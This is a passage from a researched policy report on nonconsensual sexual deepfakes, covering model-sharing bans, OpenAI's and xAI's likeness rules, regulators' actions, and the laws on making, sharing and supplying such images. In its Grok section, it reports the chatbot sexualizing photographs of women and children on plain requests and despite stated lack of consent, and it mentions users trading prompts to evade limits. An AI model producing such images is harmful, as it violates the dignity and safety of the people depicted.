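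Most of the deleted models had not turned up elsewhere by July 2025, and those on Hugging Face were no longer searchable by name there. Someone who could once find an adapter by typing an actress's name into Civitai now has to know that an archive exists. This probably means fewer downloads, though a few enthusiasts could still make many pictures.

Critics argue that bans move activity to places with less oversight, but their best evidence comes from forums rather than model-sharing sites. The House of Representatives voted for the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* examines activity on three other forums after these events. It compares each forum's deepfake sections with a mix of its other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake sections'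 earlier trend.

Activity rose instead of falling. One forum had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and 4chan's board for adult requests had about 3,294 more. On a third forum, posts tagged as AI-generated increased, but those tagged as celebrities or fakes did not change significantly.

The study concludes that the two events displaced activity, but this is hard to establish without following individual users. Better AI tools could also have caused the increase, since they would raise activity in deepfake sections but have little effect on other pornography. On the first forum, the increase began in mid-March, before either event. The results are good evidence that the events did not stop sexual deepfakes, but weaker evidence that they drove people to these forums. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of Civitai's ban, which came a few weeks later.

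The other objection is that payment companies have become unaccountable regulators of lawful content. The record largely supports this. Unnamed companies set terms the public has not seen, and Civitai responded by removing harmless portraits and fan art along with tools for abuse. The deleted models included at least two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire.

A narrower ban would have been hard to design, however. An adapter trained on clothed photographs can be combined with a pornographic adapter, so a rule against sexual likeness models would have missed most of the models that people could use for abuse. Civitai could have exempted heads of state, but its announcement makes no exception for satire or news and mentions no way to appeal.

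## Whose likeness do commercial image generators allow?

A company that runs its own image generator has more control over likenesses than a model-sharing site does, because every request passes through its servers. It can refuse a name, reject an uploaded photograph or discard a finished picture. OpenAI has tried restricting public figures, letting them opt out, and requiring consent, but each approach left some people unprotected. xAI let users edit photographs of strangers with few limits, and around the start of 2026 people used its chatbot, Grok, to make very large numbers of sexualized pictures of women and children.

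The public evidence links the Grok case to weak safeguards and commercial decisions, but it doesn't show that xAI trained its generator on users' choices of such pictures.

### Refusals and opt-outs

OpenAI's earlier image generators, the DALL·E series, broadly restricted images of public figures. Such restrictions protect people who have never heard of the product, but they also block harmless images, such as a cartoon of a president.

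On March 25, 2025, OpenAI loosened its policy on images of public figures when it added image generation to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that can produce photorealistic pictures and transform pictures users upload. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, noted that the new policy on public figures was much more permissive than DALL·E's. OpenAI now let public figures opt out of being depicted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

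Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behavior at OpenAI, argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create. In a passage quoted by BGR, she added that OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection. OpenAI therefore opened the opt-out list to anyone its models could depict.

That offer does little for private people. A model usually can't draw them from their names, so they have nothing to opt out of until somebody uploads a photograph. When Willison uploaded a selfie and asked the generator to add a bear, the person in the resulting image was clearly him. A coworker with the same selfie could have made the same request. An opt-out list could stop this only if OpenAI compared each upload with the faces of everyone on the list.

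OpenAI also checks what a picture shows. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, its system card for a later generator, describes one set of classifiers for request text, another for uploaded images, and a final check of the finished picture before the user sees it. These checks could catch a sexual picture from an innocent prompt, but they can't establish whether the person in an ordinary picture agreed to appear in it.

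### Sora and the consent rule

OpenAI tried a stricter rule in Sora, a social app for short AI-generated videos that it launched on September 30, 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a "cameo", following instructions to prove who they were. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) explains that they could then let friends use their likeness, and that the app notified them when someone did. Newsio's *OpenAI's latest Sora video generator needs approval before creating individuals* (2025) reported that the app would not generate anyone who lacked a verified cameo, whether the user typed a name or supplied a picture. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* adds that, at launch, the company restricted uploads of photorealistic people and of all videos.

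This design excludes people who do nothing, which suits private persons much better than an opt-out does. It failed almost at once for some actors. Bryan Cranston's likeness appeared in Sora videos without his permission, although the rule already prohibited this, so the failure was in enforcement. By October 20, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards against copying a voice or likeness without express consent and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

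*Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, says OpenAI's rules still allowed the likenesses of dead celebrities. Users flooded the app with videos of historical figures doing things they never would have done. After the family of Martin Luther King Jr. complained, OpenAI said it would strengthen protections for historical figures. It maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting dead public figures, but let their representatives or estates ask it not to use their likenesses.

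Somebody else therefore had to opt out on behalf of the dead. This works reasonably well for a figure with an active estate and lawyers, but less well for one whose relatives don't know that the videos exist.

OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* promises that people can revoke access to their characters at any time, and that the company takes measures to block depictions of public figures who haven't made one. But OpenAI relaxed the consent requirement for private people. SecurityBrief UK reported that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had agreed. OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly than those made with characters, especially if someone in them looked young.

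An attestation is only the user's word. The person in the photograph doesn't record or approve anything, and may never learn of the request. Civitai had the same problem with bounty buyers who claimed to have consent. The stricter moderation may still have stopped sexual videos, but the rule no longer gave everyone control over whether they appeared at all.

| Product and people covered | Rule | Who had to act |
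|---|---|---|
| DALL·E, public figures | Broad restrictions | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o images from March 2025, public figures | Allowed unless they opt out | The person depicted |
| Sora from September 2025, living people | Excluded without a verified cameo | The person, to be included |
| Sora by October 2025, dead public figures | Allowed unless representatives object | The estate or representative |
| Sora's later rule, family and friends in photographs | Allowed if the user attests to consent | The user |

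OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the closing date for the app and website, and September 24 for the interface for outside developers. The app had alarmed Hollywood (AP, 2026), but an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the company was closing it because of the need to focus and growing demand for computing power (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it.

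The closure is therefore poor evidence that a consent rule can't work commercially. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) covers the end of the app and of a $1 billion deal with Disney. The closure also didn't settle the complaints. Civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for people the videos had harmed, and closing an app doesn't delete the copies users have already posted elsewhere.

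### Should public figures be allowed?

OpenAI's reasons for allowing images of public figures are strongest for news, satire and history. A cartoonist doesn't need a senator's permission to draw the senator, and a rule requiring consent would let any politician block unflattering pictures. A teacher also can't get consent from historical figures who have died, such as Napoleon.

An opt-out list has a milder version of the same problem. Politicians who dislike satire could add themselves to the list, while less powerful people who don't know about it could still be depicted. Jang wanted a policy that treated everyone equally regardless of status, but some people can find out what a generator can draw and opt out much more easily than others.

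The case against allowing public figures is that generators make convincing fakes easy to produce, and BGR criticised OpenAI for this. A label such as "satire" may also disappear when somebody reposts the picture. Broad refusals avoid relying on labels, but they also block much legitimate speech.

Most of this disagreement concerns clothed people in public roles. It gives no reason to permit sexual pictures of an actress who hasn't consented, or of anybody's classmate. A company can allow political caricature and still refuse to sexualize any real person, if its filters can reliably distinguish the two. In its later lawsuit against xAI, Virginia argues that most major developers had built their products to prevent sexualized images.

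### Grok and the photographs of strangers

xAI launched Grok in 2023 and distributed it through X, Elon Musk's social network. Its marketing promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. In 2025 the company added a "spicy mode" for sexual content. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, the two states allege that this mode let users turn an existing photograph of a person into a sexual or nude image or video.

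In December 2025 xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Putting the editor inside X made abuse unusually easy. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could take an ordinary photograph from someone's post, have Grok sexualize it and circulate the result on the same site. Abusers didn't need a likeness adapter and could target people who weren't famous.

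Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users had Grok undress children, put them in sexualized positions and sometimes show them being physically harmed. Short, plain requests were enough to get Grok to do this.

Researchers' estimates of the scale measure different things. Computer Weekly reported on a study by Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these showed people who appeared to be women. This implies that about 43% of all the images showed women wearing very little. The figures don't measure how many of the women were real or had objected. Minimal attire can include a swimsuit that someone asked Grok to add to their own photograph.

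Another analysis found that Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). That is roughly 161,000 images in a day. Multiplying this figure by the length of the scandal would not give a reliable total, because use was changing quickly and that day may have been unusually busy.

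Vergnolle cites "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, linking to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's figure is an estimate, so the true number could be lower. Even with a wide margin of error, a mainstream product would have produced a very large number of sexualized images of children.

### xAI's changes

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. xAI responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the abuse continued and that the change "simply made that generation profitable". Requiring payment can also deter abuse because subscribers may be easier to identify, so the change alone doesn't reveal xAI's motive.

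X then said that Grok would stop "undressing" pictures of real people in places where this was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). This protection depends on where the user is, or appears to be, so a user in a country with weaker laws could still make such a picture of someone in Britain.

Virginia alleges that, despite the restrictions, users could still make nonconsensual sexual images through Grok's separate app and website, and that they openly traded prompts for getting around its limits. In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Users may have made these images before the company promised changes, but it still had not removed them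 five months later.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that, in tests by Reuters, Grok sexualized people even when users said the subjects had not consented. This is stronger evidence of a failed safeguard than the stored pictures are, because the requests themselves ruled out consent. The article appeared in October but doesn't date the tests, so it can't show how Grok behaved that month.

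xAI has blamed its users. In July 2026 it sued one, accusing him of evading Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, responded to the state lawsuits by saying that people who made prohibited content had deliberately broken its terms and worked aggressively to bypass its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026).

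Some users certainly did look for ways around the limits, but that does not easily explain why plain requests worked in January. Virginia's lawsuit also quotes published instructions from Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. These told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. If the quotations are accurate, the company itself had told Grok to give doubtful requests the benefit of the doubt, which further weakens the explanation that users got around the limits.

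### What the regulators have done

Investigations began within weeks of the first reports, but none of those listed here had produced a final decision against xAI or X by the dates shown.

| Authority | First public step in 2026 | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Investigation opened January 12 | Open and narrowed on October 14 |
| California attorney general | Investigation announced January 14 | No state had sued before November 23 |
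| European Commission | Investigation announced in late January | No outcome by December 3 |
| Paris prosecutors | Search of X's office on February 3 | Investigating judges in charge since May |
| City of Baltimore | Lawsuit filed March 24 | Allegations reported, no ruling |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits filed November 23 | Unresolved on December 2 |

Ofcom's investigation concerns X's duties to protect British users from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. In October, Ofcom dropped its assessment of several child protection duties without making findings on them (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had discovered that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, and the company had fixed this. Ofcom said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

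If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before deciding. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment providers, advertisers or internet companies withdraw their services.

However, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because British law did not cover that kind of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. A picture that someone made in the standalone app and never posted on X would fall outside this part of the investigation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble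 over deepfakes?*.

The European case depends partly on whether X assessed the danger beforehand. Large platforms in the European Union must identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok, which was either part of the platform or closely enough related to it. If the Commission accepts this, a platform could no longer leave a built-in image generator out of its risk reports by treating it as a separate product.

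The French investigation also covers X's algorithms and alleged Holocaust denial by Grok. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor asked judges in May to place him, xAI and others under formal investigation, a request that does not establish guilt.

In the United States, the City of Baltimore (2026) sued xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX months before any state did. Virginia and Oregon later brought separate but coordinated cases under consumer protection law. Both accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each willful violation.

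### Did demand drive xAI's decisions?

Sexual pictures were popular with some Grok users. PhillyVoice reported that image generation had caused a surge in engagement with Grok since the start of the year. Musk helped publicise the trend on December 31 by posting a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Although he was making fun of himself rather than undressing a stranger, his post advertised the same editing ability.

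The surge came after xAI released the editor to everyone, so it can't explain that release, but it could have influenced how quickly the company restricted the feature. Proving this would require internal records, such as messages in which managers weighed lost engagement against safety, or tests of how many users left when the filters became stricter.

Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed spicy mode to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. Vergnolle similarly attributes the missing safeguards to the pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents, described in the press, suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small is good evidence that safety was a low priority, but a company may neglect safety to save money or move fast without intending to profit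 from abuse. The marketing of spicy mode is better evidence that xAI wanted customers interested in sexual content. Neither the team's size nor the marketing shows that xAI wanted pictures of people who had not consented.

OpenAI has been more explicit about demand, though for fictional characters. Newsio reported that OpenAI executives had seen strong interest in using AI to interact with familiar stories and characters. Sora allowed characters from popular franchises unless someone blocked them, but required living people to opt in. OpenAI was therefore willing to cite user interest to justify a permissive rule for characters, while keeping a stricter one for real people's likenesses.

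### Did users' choices train the generators?

These product decisions are not preference optimization in the engineers' sense, because a company can change a system prompt or remove a filter in an afternoon without retraining the model. Grok only had to be able to edit clothing, and its product rules had to allow it. Bouchaud and Semenzin's tests showed that many open editing models can edit clothing too.

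Companies differ in what they disclose about training on users' reactions. Midjourney has described using votes and likes, while the developers of Qwen-Image, a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, have described using annotators' judgements. The reported allegations in the Virginia and Oregon cases concern Grok's safeguards and marketing, and do not include a claim that xAI tuned its image model on users' choices. (A separate lawsuit concerns illegal images in its training data.)

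If a company trained a model on users' choices in an unfiltered editing service, the danger to private people would be greater than with typed prompts. In an editing request, the uploaded photograph supplies the face, and the model only has to learn how to change the rest. If users asked the service to undress someone in a photograph, rejected the clumsy versions and saved the convincing ones, a model trained on those choices could become better at undressing anybody, including people who are not in its training data.

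This is an inference that does not appear to have been tested in published work. Refusing such requests before generation would avoid the problem. A company that only hid the finished pictures would also have to delete them from its logs, along with any reward model scores for them.

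## What does the law say about sexual images made without consent?

In England and Wales, and in South Korea, making a realistic sexual image of an adult without their consent is a crime even if nobody else sees it. US federal law punishes people who publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request, but the main statute doesn't forbid making them or supplying the tools. Laws in all these places are poorly suited to cases where a generator sexualizes someone without being asked to.

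Sexual images of children fall under separate and stricter laws, so the rules below concern adults unless they say otherwise.

### Making an image

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created an offence of making a "purported intimate image" of another adult in England and Wales. The offence took effect on February 6, 2026. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person and show them in an intimate state, which includes nudity, sexual acts and being covered only by underwear. The offence covers only synthetic or altered images.

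Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made the image intentionally, without the person's consent and without reasonably believing that the person had consented. In judging whether a belief was reasonable, a court considers what the defendant did to check. Prosecutors don't have to prove harm, a sexual motive or any plan to share the image. A defendant who proves a "reasonable excuse" has a defence, and ministers must review that defence within two years.

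Asking for such an image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it or the person asked lives abroad. This covers public requests, and a bounty for nude pictures of a named actress would be a clear example. A bounty for an adapter of her face, with clothed example pictures, probably would not count, because the buyer is asking for a tool rather than an intimate image.

The law on prompts is less clear, because the Act refers to requests made to people. A user who privately prompts a generator for a nude picture of a coworker has probably committed the making offence if the picture appears. If a filter blocks the prompt, the user may have committed neither offence.

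South Korea punishes more private conduct. In September 2024, after reports that students were sharing sexual deepfakes of classmates and teachers on Telegram, the National Assembly removed the need to prove that the maker meant to distribute the image. It also criminalized possessing, buying, storing or viewing one. The next month, a Seoul court sentenced a man to ten years in prison, later reduced to nine on appeal, for making and distributing sexual deepfakes of dozens of women, including fellow graduates of Seoul National University. Police reported catching 682 people for sexual deepfake crimes in 2024, 548 of them teenagers. These figures show that police can find people who target private victims, but not whether the tougher law deters anyone.

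The main U.S. federal law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), does not make it a crime to create a sexual image of someone without their consent. A bill before Congress, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, would let the person depicted sue the maker. The person suing would have to show that the maker acted knowingly, and knew or recklessly ignored both the lack of consent and the likelihood that the image would cause them harm. They could also sue anyone who knowingly shared the image, held it intending to share it, or asked for and received it.

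The bill sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue after discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later, and the court could let them use a pseudonym. But they would still need to know whom to sue, and according to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to tell who made an image.

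The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, but the bill stalled in the House. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) reports that Hilton appealed again in November and said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. The House still had not voted by December 2, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of politicians' positions. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, warns on its campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break.

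Senator Cynthia Lummis objected in 2024 that an earlier version of the bill was too broad and could lead to many lawsuits against platforms that were trying to remove deepfakes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, replies that the bill targets the people who make and spread the images, not the platforms. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness supports that reply for a platform that is unaware of an image, but less so for one that has left an image up after someone reported it.

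### Sharing an image

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without their consent. Prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or that publication caused it. Harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The offense doesn't cover images that depict a matter of public concern or something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. It is also a crime to threaten to publish such a forgery in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress.

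Consent to making an image doesn't count as consent to publishing it. An actor who lets a partner generate a nude picture of him can still be a victim if the partner posts it.

The Act applies only if a reasonable person couldn't tell the forgery from an authentic picture. This excludes drawings and obviously artificial images, however humiliating. Someone who posts a convincing fake under a large "AI-generated" label could also argue that the Act doesn't apply, since viewers would know the image was fake. The DEFIANCE Act would rule out that argument in civil cases by covering realistic forgeries regardless of any label or context.

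The wording also leaves room for dispute about adult performers. The better reading is probably that a performer never exposed what the forgery depicts, since the scene did not happen, but a defendant might argue that she has already exposed her body commercially.

Under the federal definition, an intimate image must show certain bare body parts or sexually explicit conduct. Many of the pictures people made with Grok showed women in swimwear, so they would generally fall outside this definition.

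The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect when President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins interprets that part as aimed at users who post images rather than at platforms (*President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law*, 2025). In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, among other crimes, in what federal prosecutors called the first conviction under the Act.

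The Online Safety Act 2023 had already made it a crime in Britain to share intimate images without consent or threaten to do so. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) notes that the offence explicitly includes deepfakes. The basic offence does not require harm or an intention to cause it, so prosecutors have less to prove than in the United States.

The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires every member state to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 14, 2027. At a minimum, states must punish anyone who makes or alters such an image and then makes it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm to the person shown. They can go further, but they don't have to punish people who make these images and keep them private. The minimum rule covers images in which a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, so a simple nude picture may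 not qualify.

### Failing to remove an image

The Take It Down Act requires a covered platform to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it or their representative, even if the platform had no part in making or posting it. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual.

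The TAKE IT DOWN Act's notice-and-removal duty covers public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. It excludes email and broadband providers. Platforms had a year to prepare before the duty began on May 19, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Notice-and-removal obligations for platforms under the TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

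The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces platforms' duty to take these images down. In May it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells people to report platforms that miss the deadline. These steps make it easier to find violations, but they don't show how many platforms comply.

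The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* places a 48-hour duty on search engines as well as platforms. The UK government describes it as a duty to have proportionate systems for removing the reported image and anything "substantially the same". This is broader than the American duty, which a user might evade by cropping the picture slightly, but it is also more likely to lead to the removal of other images by mistake.

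According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), ministers can also appoint "trusted flaggers" to report images and set up a register of images that services must block. A person or company that disobeys a formal Ofcom decision to remove intimate images commits a crime. The offences of making and requesting images will become "priority offences", so regulated services must try to prevent such content from appearing as well as remove it.

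Some chatbots are outside these duties because they don't let users interact with each other, search several websites or produce pornography. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the duties to AI services, but it doesn't extend them itself. For now, a removal duty does little about a picture that a chatbot has shown only to the person who asked for it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a timely, careful and non-arbitrary way, though EU law sets no general 48-hour deadline. If platforms remove a post, they must tell the person who posted it why, and large platforms must let that person complain.

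### Supplying the tool

Since June 29, 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer "a generator of purported intimate images". Hanson and Levitt, two British ministers, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the aim was to ban "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one. The definition is much wider, covering anything for creating such images or helping to create them. This includes a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which seems to include an adapter file.

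The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was supplying the tool for that use. A supplier therefore can't avoid liability by calling an undressing app a fashion tool. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone made an image with it, or that the supplier knew of a particular victim. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on someone without consent.

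If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it is guilty too. A site that stores a tool uploaded by a user is not liable if it didn't know what the tool was and removed it promptly after finding out. Osborne Clarke's summary lists possession among the banned acts, but the section on images of adults does not, so just downloading a tool is not this offence.

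The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new law in October. The offence was then less than four months old, so it was too early to know how courts would apply the reasonable person test to tools with many uses.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to add to the EU's AI Act a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those that companies sell without reasonable safeguards against it. The agreement gave companies until December 2, 2026 to comply.

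The Take It Down Act does not make it an offence to supply a tool for making such images, so Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudification apps and Grok's images of people in swimwear, but argues that the law is so broad that it clearly violates the First Amendment. He objects to how Minnesota wrote its ban, and a narrower one might survive.

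The maximum prison terms differ greatly.

| Conduct involving a synthetic image of an adult | Place | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| Making or requesting | England and Wales | 6 months |
| Supplying a tool | England and Wales | 3 years |
| Publishing | United States, federal law | 2 years |
| Threatening to publish | United States, federal law | 18 months |
| Making or distributing | South Korea | 7 years |
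| Possessing or viewing | South Korea | 3 years |

In England and Wales, the maximum prison term for supplying an undressing app is six times the maximum for using one. One supplier can enable thousands of users, which is a good reason for the difference.

### A coworker's photograph

Suppose a man copies a coworker's photograph from her social media page, uses an app to make a realistic nude version, and keeps it on his phone.

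In England and Wales he has committed the making offence, and the app's supplier has probably committed the tool offence. In South Korea he could go to prison for making the picture or just for keeping it. The Take It Down Act does not apply to him because he hasn't published anything. If the DEFIANCE Act became law, the coworker could sue him for making the picture, provided she could show that he was at least reckless about the likely harm.

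All of these laws depend on somebody finding out about the picture. The coworker doesn't know it exists, and the app's operator has little reason to tell her.

If he posts it on a public forum, he probably also commits the American publishing offence, since proof of harm to her reputation or mental health would be enough. She can now demand that the forum remove it, but she would have to make the same demand of every other site where it appears, because each platform is responsible only for its own copies.

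A removal request to an undressing app may achieve nothing. Congress included businesses that regularly make nonconsensual images available, which could cover such an app, but they only have to remove images *published* on the platform. A picture that the app delivered only to its customer arguably doesn't qualify. A British conviction could help more directly, because the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a new order to delete images, and courts must give reasons if they don't make one.

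### An adapter with clothed samples

Suppose someone uploads an adapter for an actress's face to a model-sharing site. The sample pictures show her in a coat, and the description doesn't mention sex. Other people download it and combine it with a pornographic adapter.

When someone uploads an adapter that generates an actress's likeness, nobody has made an intimate image yet, so the laws on making and sharing such images don't apply to the uploader. The actress can't use the Take It Down Act to remove the adapter, because the adapter is not an intimate image. The DEFIANCE Act would not change this. In England and Wales, a user who later generates a nude picture of her commits the offence of making an intimate image without her consent.

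The British tool offence is the only one of these laws that might apply to the uploader. It covers "facilitating" the creation of intimate images, which a face adapter can do. But the adapter can also create clothed pictures of the actress. Prosecutors would have to convince a court that a reasonable person would see the upload as meant for sexual use, and the clothed samples would weaken their case.

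Other circumstances could outweigh the samples. For example, the uploader may have shared the adapter in a forum for sexual deepfakes, recommended a pornographic adapter to go with it, or trained it on nude pictures. A "safe for work only" notice would be weak evidence that the uploader took all reasonable steps, since it doesn't prevent anything. The site would not be liable until it knew that the file was an illegal generator, and it could hardly know this when the evidence is in another forum.

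Civitai's total ban went further than the criminal law, because the site could remove a likeness adapter without proving what it was for. Laws on likeness, rather than those on intimate images, determine whether the actress can object to the adapter as an unauthorised use of her face.

### Sexualization that nobody requested

In the last case, a company tunes its generator with a reward model that has learned to give higher scores to images with bare skin. A user asks for a picture of a well-known politician giving a speech, receives a realistic one in which she is topless, and deletes it.

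The British offence of making an intimate image requires an intention to create one, which the user did not have. The company intended to build a generator, not to make this picture. Nobody has knowingly published the picture, as the Take It Down Act requires, or knowingly made it, as the DEFIANCE Act would require.

The British tool offence doesn't fit well either. A reasonable person would not normally think that a company supplies a general image generator for the purpose of undressing politicians just because the generator occasionally does so. The case against the company would be stronger if its own tests had shown that the generator often sexualized named women and it released the product anyway. The company would then need to prove that it took all reasonable steps, and a court might ask why it didn't check finished pictures for nudity.

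The EU's agreed ban comes closest because it includes systems sold without reasonable safeguards. Regulators would still have to decide how rare such pictures must be for the safeguards to count as reasonable. Consumer protection law is another option, which Oregon is trying in its case over Grok.

All of this assumes a nude picture of a recognisable politician, but the experiments on reward models used prompts that named no one. These laws protect identifiable people from intimate images, so they don't apply when a generator puts an invented woman in less clothing than the user asked for. If the user posts the politician's picture instead of deleting it, the laws on sharing apply to the user, but the company's legal position is largely unchanged.

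### Do fast deadlines remove too much?

Critics of the Take It Down Act argue that it encourages platforms to remove lawful material. With 48 hours to decide, a platform is usually safer removing an image. It risks action by the FTC if it wrongly leaves the image up, but the law protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith.

The Take It Down Act also does little to discourage false reports. US copyright law lets users contest a removal and makes people liable for damages if they knowingly make a false claim of infringement. The Act's removal rules include neither safeguard. Someone could report an adult performer's consensual video, and a moderator couldn't tell from the video whether she had agreed to its publication. Politicians may also try to use the process against satire. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the bill himself.

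The law limits this danger somewhat. A valid request must concern an intimate image, so a platform can reject a complaint about a clothed caricature. The FTC can act only if a platform fails to comply "reasonably". These limits protect ordinary political cartoons better than sexual expression, because lawful and unlawful sexual images can look identical.

Supporters reply that delay is harmful because people can copy an image many times while a platform considers a complaint. Minister Alex Davies-Jones said when announcing the British duty that platforms could "no longer drag their feet", according to the UK government. The case for trusted flaggers is similar, since a platform can act faster on a report that an organisation has already checked.

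An experiment from before the Act supports the claim that platforms respond to legal pressure. In 2024, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations, and X removed all 25 within about a day. They reported the other half under X's own policy on nonconsensual nudity, and all 25 were still up three weeks later. The test involved one platform and few images, but the difference is too large to be chance.

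The same result also illustrates the critics' concern. X removed the images in response to a legal claim, and a process that removes every reported image will also remove falsely reported ones. The experiment included no false reports, so it can't show how often X would have caught them.

The FTC's reporting page is for people whose images stay up, and the Act creates no equivalent channel for people whose lawful pictures come down. Complaints to the FTC could therefore reveal slow removal without revealing excessive removal. Measuring both would require platforms to let independent reviewers examine random samples of accepted and rejected requests and contact the people who posted the images as well as those who reported them.

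## Who controls a likeness, and does the law reach training data?

Likeness laws give people some control over pictures that imitate them, including pictures that show them clothed and so fall outside the intimate-image offences. These laws give people much less control over training data. In the European Union and Britain, people can sometimes have their name or picture deleted from a preference dataset, but no law clearly entitles them to have the influence of that data removed from a reward model. Most people in the United States have no general right to either remedy.

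### The right of publicity

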